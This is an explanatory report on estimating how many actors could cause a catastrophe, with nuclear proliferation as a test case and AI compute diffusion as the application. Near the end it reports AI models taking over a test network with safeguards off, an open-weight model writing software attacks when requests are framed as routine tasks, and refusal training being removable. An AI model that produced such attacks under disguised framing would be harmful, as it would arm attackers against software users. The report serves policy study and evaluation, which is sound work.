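- **Type-2a:** a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous harm. Had it been easy to track missile submarines, for example, either side in the Cold War might have believed that it could strike first and survive. Here *n* is small and *p* is high. Bostrom notes that a handful of states able to launch a first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to.
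- **Type-2b:** very many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. His example is a world in which the usual emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming.
- **Type-0:** a technology has a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated actors would decide to use it. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. A similar mistake about a more dangerous experiment could have destroyed everyone.

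Treaties suit some of these types better than others. In Type-2a cases, the parties are states that fear retaliation, so an agreement can change their incentives. Threatening to withdraw cooperation cannot deter the apocalyptic residual, so Bostrom's remedies include much stronger policing as well as global governance.

### Does such a technology exist?

Nobody has shown that a black ball exists. Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues.

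Nielsen argues that not knowing of a danger is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide normally puts fires out, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The fire would then spread across the sands. The inhabitants would find the idea of such a fire absurd until they understood the chemistry, after which any of them could start one.

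He also answers the argument that such a disaster would already have happened by chance if it were possible. Chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, but someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones.

These arguments show that a black ball is possible but give no way of estimating how likely it is. Someone judging a particular capability can instead ask whether a catastrophe would take one successful use or hundreds.

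### Catastrophe by honest mistake

An actor can also cause a catastrophe while trying to help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone, and any one member can take a step that affects them all. If each member relies on their own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best for the group.

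The arithmetic is the same as before, except that *p* is now the chance of an honest mistake. Suppose that publishing a discovery would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory able to publish it has a 5 per cent chance of concluding the opposite. The chance of publication is 5 per cent with one laboratory, 37 per cent with nine and 92 per cent with fifty, even though every laboratory means well and is usually right.

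Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who has overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the laboratory that publishes is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the harm. In the easy nukes story, one such person reveals the secret because they believe the benefits of publication outweigh the risks.

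Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, which asks people in this position to be less ready to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disagrees, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support the principle. The objection has some force, since a rule against acting alone would also stop people who are right when the majority is wrong. It has less force when the harm is irreversible, because a laboratory that wrongly withholds a discovery can still publish it later, while publication cannot be undone.

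The curse also weakens when actors share what they know. Laboratories that pool their evidence before deciding are less likely to act on one laboratory's error, though they may all make the same mistake. An agreement to consult could therefore reduce this kind of risk even without penalties, because the parties already want the same result.

### How rare are people who would do it?

Few people want to destroy civilisation, which is a serious objection to treating every capable actor as a threat. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, almost everyone has access to weapons that could destroy the world. In the second, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can reach it. The article argues that what people want may matter even more than what weapons exist, so the second world could be more dangerous.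 If nobody in the first world would ever use the weapons, its risk is zero. If two billion people in the second could reach the weapon and each had a one in a billion chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk would be 86 per cent.

People who want to cause a catastrophe are rare, but they exist. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) lists those who have sought mass death or social collapse, including omnicidal cults, apocalyptic terrorists, nihilists, some extreme ecologists and people who see no future for their own way of life. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) gives historical examples of several kinds of people who might want such an outcome. These lists do not measure how common the motive is.

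People willing to cause a catastrophe also seldom have the skill to do it. Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Neither killed large numbers of people with either. Their failures are reassuring about capabilities that demand scarce skill, but less so as the skill needed declines. If one in ten thousand capable people would make an attempt in a given year and one attempt in a hundred would succeed, *p* is one in a million. If easier methods let one attempt in ten succeed, *p* rises tenfold even if people's motives stay the same.

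An assessor must not count competence in both *n* and *p*. If *n* includes only people who could carry out the attack, *p* should mainly reflect whether they would try. If *n* includes everyone with a relevant degree, *p* must also allow for the many who would fail.

The published figures for *p* are mostly assumptions. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a model like the one above to estimate how long civilisations last once many individuals can destroy them. Sotos used the number of people publishing biomedical papers as a guide to *n*, but he assumed his values of *p*. He also reports Cooper's value of one in ten million a year, which was also an assumption.

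Gopal and colleagues estimate the total risk instead of the risk per person. They consider the deliberate release of a virus that spreads faster than the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and kills more than a fifth of those it infects. From historical data, they estimate that the yearly chance of such a release would be between a low single-digit and a low double-digit percentage if the instructions for making the virus became widely available and people could still buy unscreened synthetic DNA. If ten thousand people could do it, a yearly chance of 2 per cent would imply a *p* of about one in 500,000, and 10 per cent about one in 100,000.

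We can't tell from experience which figure is right. To be 95 per cent confident from the record alone that *p* is no higher than one in a million, we would need about three million actor-years without a catastrophe, equivalent to ten thousand capable actors for three hundred years. Meanwhile, the choice of figure matters a great deal, because the yearly risk would reach 1 per cent with a hundred thousand capable people if *p* is one in ten million, but with only a thousand if *p* is one in 100,000.

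## Estimate how many actors are capable, and test the method on nuclear weapons

The yearly risk depends on *n*, the number of capable actors. Nobody publishes a list of them, but an assessor is more likely to know roughly what a capability costs. The assessor can use that cost to estimate how many actors could pay, then subtract those that something other than money would stop.

### From a cost to a number of buyers

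Small budgets are more common than large ones. Among firms, cities and many other populations, the number with at least a given budget roughly follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold cut in the budget multiplies the number by the same factor. A fall in cost then raises the number able to pay by this rule:

**new number = old number × (old cost / new cost)ᵃ**

The exponent *a* depends on how quickly the number of actors that can afford the capability grows as its cost falls. A tenfold fall in cost multiplies that number by ten if *a* is 1, and by about three if *a* is 0.5. The table starts with four actors that can afford $1 billion.

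| Cost | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $100 million | 13 | 20 | 40 |
| $10 million | 40 | 100 | 400 |
| $1 million | 126 | 500 | 4,000 |

A fall in cost from $1 billion to $10 million raises the number of capable actors from four to 400 if *a* is 1, but only to 40 if *a* is 0.5, and the gap widens as the cost falls further. Counting the actors at two budgets gives an estimate of *a*. If ten organisations could spend $500 million and fifty could spend $50 million, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of actors by five, so *a* is about 0.7.

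The same exponent, *a*, also determines how fast the number of actors able to pay grows as the cost falls. If the cost halves every two years, that number doubles every two years when *a* is 1 and every four years when *a* is 0.5.

The relevant budget is the amount an actor could divert to this one project, which may be a small part of its income. States, private organisations and individuals need separate counts, because *a* will differ between them and a treaty applies to them in different ways. The power law also fails at the extremes. For example, it could yield 400 capable states, when only about 200 states exist.

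### Filters that money does not remove

An actor with enough money may still lack the materials. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing this material is the most difficult step, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). The US Central Intelligence Agency once estimated that Iraq, freed from sanctions and inspections, would need five to seven years to make enough for a bomb. According to a history on exportcontrols.info, Iraq would have needed less than a year if it had obtained the material illicitly abroad.

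Skilled people are also scarce, partly because of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. A rival who steals the blueprints doesn't get all of it, but people who have it take it with them when they move. Gernot Zippe had worked in the Soviet Union on centrifuges, the machines that now enrich most uranium. After his release in 1956, American officials persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, and Wood and colleagues trace a new generation of American and European machines to his work there.

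A lack of tacit knowledge seems to delay projects more often than it prevents them. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in a 2025 lecture that Japan's centrifuges work but keep breaking, because its engineers have not learned how to make them last. He also described an Australian team of at most six people, none with experience in the field. They took about six years to produce a working centrifuge, and theirs was the slowest programme on record.

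An actor with enough money and skill can therefore still fail because the project takes too long. A six-year project has to survive budget cuts, changes of leadership and the departure of key staff. The actor also has to keep it secret if others would respond by bombing the site, cutting off trade or arresting the people involved.

The last filter is whether an actor wants to do it. This filter has to stay separate from the others because it affects how many actors defect, not how many are capable.

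Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 actors could pay for the project. If a quarter of them could get the materials, 100 remain. If half of those could find the skilled people, 50 remain. If two-fifths of those could keep the project going long enough, 20 remain. If half of those could hide it until it was finished, 10 actors are capable. If one in five of them wanted the capability, there would be two likely defectors.

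Each fraction must be a share of the actors that passed the earlier filters. If every actor that could get the materials also had the skilled people, the second filter would remove nobody, and there would be twenty capable actors instead of ten. The filters can also weaken as the cost falls, as they did with nuclear weapons.

### How enrichment became small and cheap

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Weapon-grade uranium usually contains over 90 per cent uranium-235, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by using the small difference in weight between the two isotopes.

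During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project enriched uranium partly by gaseous diffusion. In this process, a gas containing uranium meets a membrane with microscopic pores. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they strike the membrane and pass through it more often. Each passage changes the mixture very little, so making bomb material takes about a thousand large stages in a row.

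A gas centrifuge does the same job with a tube that spins so fast that its wall can move at up to a kilometre per second. The heavier molecules press closer to the wall. A slow circulation of gas up and down the tube then repeats the separation along its whole length, so a bomb takes a hundred stages or fewer. In his lecture, Kemp compared the wartime diffusion plant, K-25, with a centrifuge plant that could make the same amount of material, enough for about twenty weapons a year:

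| | K-25 | About 2,500 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 44 acres | 0.6 acres |
| Electricity | three times that of Detroit | that of an office building of the same size |
| Time to switch a plant of this type from reactor fuel to bomb material | about a year | about a day |

K-25 also employed 12,000 people. Costs have fallen similarly, though the comparison is less exact. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or some $26 billion in 2014 prices. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's 2014 estimate that a centrifuge plant for one bomb a year could cost as little as $20 million. The Manhattan Project cost 1,300 times as much, but it paid for several routes to fissile material at once and for the design of the bomb, while the $20 million buys one small plant.

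Centrifuges also made uranium enrichment easier to hide. A centrifuge plant needs little power and no special building. The gas inside is below atmospheric pressure, so a leaking pipe draws air in and releases almost no detectable uranium. By Kemp's account, the United States missed Libya's centrifuge programme for 16 years and China's for about 21, and took 34 years to conclude officially that the Soviet Union had centrifuges. The countries he listed took about two years, on average, to develop the technology.

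### Kennedy's forecast and the states that could have built a bomb

On 21 March 1963, President Kennedy told a news conference that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. More than sixty years later there are nine: Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa also built weapons and gave them up.

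Kennedy's forecast was conditional. He was defending talks on a nuclear test ban, and he said that the numbers would rise "unless we are successful". Three of the four nuclear powers signed a partial test ban that August. He was also roughly right about how many states would be able to build a bomb.

Researchers call that ability nuclear latency. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed it between 1939 and 2012, but only ten of them acquired weapons. They counted any state with a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. This test is generous because it includes laboratory-sized plants. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states using a similar definition.

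| Group | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All states | about 195 |
| Could build a basic centrifuge, according to Kemp | nearly all |
| Had an enrichment or reprocessing plant at some time | 31 |
| Sought nuclear weapons, or at least the option of building them, according to Kemp | about 25 |
| Built nuclear weapons | 10 |
| Have them now | 9 |

The two middle rows overlap without matching, because some states wanted a weapon and never built a plant.

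The gap between "nearly all" and 31 comes from two meanings of *capable*. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) points out that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan can already make fissile material and could build a bomb quickly. South Korea is rich and technically advanced but has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, according to *Nuclear Newcomers Club* by the Russian think tank PIR Center, so it would need much longer. Counting the two groups together produces alarming numbers, such as Greenpeace's 2005 statement, criticised by Sagan (2010), that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. Any count of capable actors should include how long they would need.

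Starting from one state in 1945 and a 1,300-fold fall in cost, the cost formula gives 36 capable states if *a* is 0.5 and 1,300 if *a* is 1. The lower figure is close to 31, but that is luck, since nobody had measured *a* beforehand and the fall in cost is uncertain. The estimate of who could pay is more informative. Almost every government can find $20 million, yet only about one state in twenty has ever built the weapon, so the filters, not money, explain nearly all of the difference.

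The timing also suggests that technology was not the main restraint on states. Kemp thinks that technology stopped holding them back in the 1970s and 1980s. If it had been the main restraint until then, the number of states with enrichment or reprocessing plants should have climbed afterwards, but Fuhrmann and Tkach found that this number has stayed roughly constant since the early 1970s.

### Why most of them held back

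Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, calls it an anomaly that so few of the states widely believed to be seeking nuclear weapons ever acquired them. There are at least five explanations, and an assessor has to know which of them account for the low number before applying the nuclear case to other capabilities.

One is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. In return, they may share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises promise to work towards disarmament. Almost every state has joined. The number of states with sensitive plants levelled off at about the time the treaty came into force, so the timing fits. New weapons programmes have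 also become rarer. Kemp counts one about every three years since 1940, but only one every six years since 1990.

But inspectors cannot physically stop a breach. Kemp estimates that a large commercial centrifuge plant could produce the material for its first bomb in about a day and a half, before governments had met to discuss the inspectors' report. States are deterred by what other governments might do once they know about the breach.

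Pressure from the great powers is therefore hard to separate from the treaty. Since the 1970s the United States has refused to let its nuclear customers reprocess American fuel without its permission, and Kemp says only Japan has received it. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment as well in order to buy reactors. But the Emirati promise lapses if another state in the region is allowed to enrich, and the United States is negotiating a deal with Saudi Arabia that appears to contain no such ban. American suppliers also have less leverage than they once had, because customers can buy from Russia or South Korea instead.

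Pressure is expensive for the states that apply it. Kemp puts the cost to the United States at about $360 billion for sanctions on Iran since 1995, mostly in lost trade, and $1.7 trillion for the Iraq War. He offers these figures as rough indications of scale.

Alliances may explain why some of the most capable states have not built nuclear weapons. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all have an American promise of defence. In Barrett's terms, such a promise lowers *c*, because a state gives up less by forgoing a weapon if an ally's weapons already protect it. Britain and France, however, built bombs despite having the same ally. Japan's prime minister asked President Carter in 1977 for the right to reprocess, and Kemp interprets this to mean that Japan wanted to be able to build a weapon if the Soviet Union attacked. Evidently, a state can forgo the bomb because of a guarantee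 and still want to keep the option of building one.

Many governments may not have wanted nuclear weapons. Kincade observed that the testing and deployment of these weapons slowed while knowledge of how to make them became more widespread. He suggested that domestic political decisions mattered at least as much as the efforts of supplier states.

Kemp estimates that a country that builds civilian reactors has a 62 per cent chance of eventually using them to pursue a weapon. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, considers the link between nuclear power and weapons overstated. The figures partly support Miller's view, because Kemp's list of weapons programmes includes states that wanted only the option of building a weapon. Ten states have built weapons, four of them before civilian nuclear power existed, so at most six of the 32 countries with nuclear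 power in Kemp's sample, about a fifth, can have gone from reactors to a bomb.

Finally, some programmes may have failed through bad management. Libya's centrifuge programme escaped notice for 16 years partly because so little was happening, and Libya never got a weapon. An incompetent programme is difficult to tell from a half-hearted one, since both move slowly and end without a weapon.

Only ten states built nuclear weapons and 21 could have but didn't, so no statistical method will cleanly separate these causes. Several often applied to the same state. Japan, for example, is a party to the treaty and an American ally, buys American fuel, and has strong domestic opposition to nuclear weapons.

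### How much did control of technology matter?

Governments have put much of their effort into restricting access to sensitive equipment, partly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that these restrictions matter less than people think. Nearly any state can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, he says, without foreign help or materials that export controls could withhold. He relies on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. If he is right, restricting technology will not stop a determined state, and governments should address the reasons states want weapons.

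Carlson (2022) holds that the difficulty of developing enrichment and reprocessing remains a major obstacle. The record of foreign help supports this view. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* lists Soviet help to China, Chinese help to Pakistan, and the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, which supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. States would probably not have risked buying from smugglers if they could easily have built the machines on their own.

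The two views conflict less than they seem to. A state with six years and no fear of discovery can probably do without foreign suppliers, but a state that is in a hurry or has few engineers gains a great deal from buying. Export controls delay the second kind of state, which is useful only if other governments use the delay to persuade it to stop. Kemp's evidence also covers only states. A private group would find it much harder to keep a laboratory running in secret for years, and controls on materials may well restrain it more than a state.

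### The nuclear order in 2026

The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it, and they adopt a final document only if all agree. They last adopted one in 2010. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, who presided, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The American delegation insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards.

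The treaty is still in force. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences stalled over a single regional dispute and concludes that such meetings should not focus on regional issues. When any party can block a document, the failure to adopt one is weak evidence about whether the others are keeping their promises. Withdrawals, new enrichment plants and lost inspections are better evidence, and some of that evidence is also unfavorable.

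North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The IAEA has been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran had made 10 per cent more centrifuges than it installed at its declared sites up to May 2025, it would have over 1,300 spare advanced machines. They would fit into about 14,000 square feet if packed as densely as those at Iran's Fordow plant. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that other countries are considering their own enrichment plants in case supplies fail. These plants would make reactor fuel, but they would also increase the number of latent nuclear states.

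New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The two states held about 90 per cent of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Under Barrett's assumptions, two states can always sustain an agreement, yet New START lapsed while the NPT, with nearly two hundred members, survived. Most NPT members agree not to acquire weapons they have little desire for, whereas Russia and the United States would have had to limit weapons they already owned and valued.

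### What carries over to other capabilities

The nuclear record shows that it is a mistake to assume that everyone who can afford a capability can produce it, or that everyone who can produce it is likely to. It also shows that a state can stay capable for decades without defecting, so a treaty need not keep *n* small if it can limit how many capable states want to defect.

That reassurance depends on who the actors are. All the nuclear programmes in Kemp's count belonged to governments, which have territory, trade and cities to lose. Other governments could find out who was responsible and punish them. If a capability spreads to thousands of private groups, the low rate at which governments chose to build bombs is weak evidence of what those groups would do.

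Pressure on individual actors does not scale well either. A great power can afford to spend $360 billion restraining each new weapons programme at Kemp's rate of one every five or six years, but it could not spend that much on each of a hundred programmes at once.

The greatest difference is that even a perfect design for a nuclear weapon is useless without fissile material, which does not occur in nature in usable form. Inspectors can weigh the material and count the plants that make it. Centrifuges later shrank those plants to the size of a gymnasium, but every new nuclear power still had to obtain the material.

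A capability that consists mainly of information has no such requirement. Anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing and give it away without losing their own. For advanced AI and synthetic DNA, an assessor therefore has to look for a physical input that plays the same role as fissile material, then check whether falling costs are reducing the amount an actor needs.

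## Apply the estimate to advanced AI

Developers train an AI model by running a learning algorithm over a large body of data. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers measure the processing power this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute is the obvious candidate for a physical input that plays the role of fissile material. Because compute has a price, an assessor can begin by asking how many actors could pay for a training run.

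That price falls quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

### Why the largest investors get there first

Pilz and colleagues trace the fall to two causes. Better chips buy more compute for each dollar, and better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If *i* is the money invested, *f*ₕ converts it into a compute budget and *f*ₐ converts that budget into the model's performance, *p*:

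***p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).**

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. More actors can afford a given level of performance as its cost falls (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Followers therefore gain abilities that leaders already have, while the leaders move on to better ones.

Suppose that a dangerous capability appears once performance passes a certain level. The largest investor gets there first, and the rest follow in order of budget:

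**years behind = log(leader's budget / follower's budget) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)**

If chips and algorithms together become four times as efficient each year, an actor with $10 million is about 20 months behind one with $100 million, and an actor with $100,000 is five years behind. If the leader spends $1 billion instead, the actor with $10 million is 40 months behind because the leader reaches the capability sooner. The actor with $10 million still reaches it at the same time as before.

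The access effect matters more for counting capable actors, because causing a catastrophe requires a certain level of performance, however far ahead the leaders are. The performance effect determines who reaches that level first, and so which few developers a government would need to watch at the start.

This order may not always hold. Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model of the same period. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Leaders may also release a model before anyone has noticed what it can do. And where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, followers eventually match the leaders.

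A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, fits the expected order. AISI built a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were present, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, so a capability can be cheap to use even when creating it is very expensive.

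### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates for language models range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things. The threefold estimate comes from comparing how well models of different ages and sizes predict text. An estimate of about sixfold comes from combining scores on many tests into one scale and allowing for the compute each model used. The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, come from tracking the smallest training run that matches the score of an earlier leading model.

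The table shows how the cost of a $100 million training run would change at each rate. The last column also includes the hardware trend that Pilz and colleagues cite, in which the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cost after three years | Cost with cheaper hardware too |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $3.7 million | $1.3 million |
| 6 times | $463,000 | $164,000 |
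| 16 times | $24,400 | $8,600 |
| 60 times | $463 | $164 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a general forecast. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. At the bottom row's rate of decline, anyone could have trained an equivalent model in 2026 for the price of a phone.

The estimated rate at which AI models come to need less compute depends heavily on which models one compares. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scored 133 in December 2024 with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. But GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and less than six months later the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. At a threefold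 reduction a year, an elevenfold reduction should have taken just over two years.

Better algorithms probably don't account for all of that speed. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative, and followers know which methods worked, may learn from a leader's outputs, and can tune their models to do well on public tests. The faster rates therefore apply to followers catching up with a leader, and would probably drop if there were no leader to learn from. The slower rates are a better guide to what an actor could do alone.

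The same rule as before converts these costs into numbers of actors. Suppose ten organisations can afford the $100 million run. If the cost falls threefold a year, then after three years 52 could afford an equivalent run if *a* is 0.5, and 270 if *a* is 1. If it falls sixfold a year, the figures are 147 and 2,160. The same filters apply, since large training runs require skilled engineers and leading developers now publish little about their methods. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4.

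### The frontier gets more expensive

The best available model costs more and more to train, even as the cost of any fixed level of performance falls. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 cost up to $100 million three years later. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, about 24 times as much as GPT-4 required. If the price of compute halved every two years between the two models, Grok 4 cost about ten times as much to train as GPT-4.

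The number of actors able to train the world's best model can therefore fall while the number able to match last year's best model rises. A government that regulates only the largest training runs may have few developers to oversee, and those developers are the most likely to discover a new danger. But the government would miss actors who later reach the same capability with smaller runs.

### How many large models will there be?

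The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American framework issued in January 2025 used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

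| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

They began with the total compute available for AI, which they assumed would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This was an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They then divided this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, with the largest model of each year taking between 5 and 50 per cent. They ran the calculation a thousand times with different values to get the intervals.

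Kumar and Manning fitted their method to data from 2020 to 2023, so the fact that its intervals contain every actual count from those years is weaker evidence for the method than they believe. The result for 2024 is more persuasive because they left that year out of the fit. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had counted 24. However, they had set the size of the year's largest model to match the real one. Their data also cover only notable models, so the medians are probably too low.

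By April 2025, about 30 models were above the lower threshold and two were above the higher one, roughly in line with the forecast. The forecast for 2026 is much harder to check because developers seldom disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives no figure for three of the year's leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any count for 2026 would rest largely on guesses about the most important models.

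Even a correct forecast could leave out capable models. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below both thresholds, yet it scored almost as well as GPT-5. As algorithms improve, models trained with the same amount of compute perform better each year, so an agreement meant to hold performance below a fixed level would have to keep lowering its compute limit.

Kumar and Manning also forecast that about 15 models a year through 2028 would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. If only models near the frontier were dangerous, regulators would have a roughly constant number to inspect each year. If the danger begins at a fixed level, the growing totals in the table better estimate how many models they would need to inspect.

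### Models are not actors

A hundred models could come from far fewer capable actors, because one developer can release several. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within five months, which count as three models. The forecast doesn't specify the number of developers. If the largest run takes half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5 per cent, up to twenty can.

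The number of states is smaller still. The highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's table all come from American or Chinese companies, so in Barrett's terms *N* may be two. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, found in its evaluation of an earlier Kimi model that more Chinese companies were reaching the level of China's best models, but this doesn't increase the number of states.

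Counting models can also greatly underestimate the number of capable actors. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. One such open-weight model can make thousands of people capable actors, none of whom appears in a count of developers.

### Ways to avoid the cost of training

An actor can buy access to a model, download it, steal it or imitate it. Buying access is the easiest of these to control, because the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts.

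Publication removes that control permanently. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove this training, and they may not need to. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to write working attacks on software when the request was presented as an ordinary technical task.

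Running the largest of these models still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Few individuals own that many, but people can rent them, and smaller models improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

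Stealing a model has the same effect as publishing it, except that fewer people get it at first. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The theft may be harder to notice than a theft of uranium, because the owner still has the original.

An actor can also train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 performs much worse at cyberattacks than the best American models.

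### How far behind are open-weight models?

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones shows how long leaders can expect to keep a capability to themselves. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at three months. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months, or six if the open-weight model had to outscore the closed one rather than come close. CAISI has found longer lags. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. It put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind the US frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

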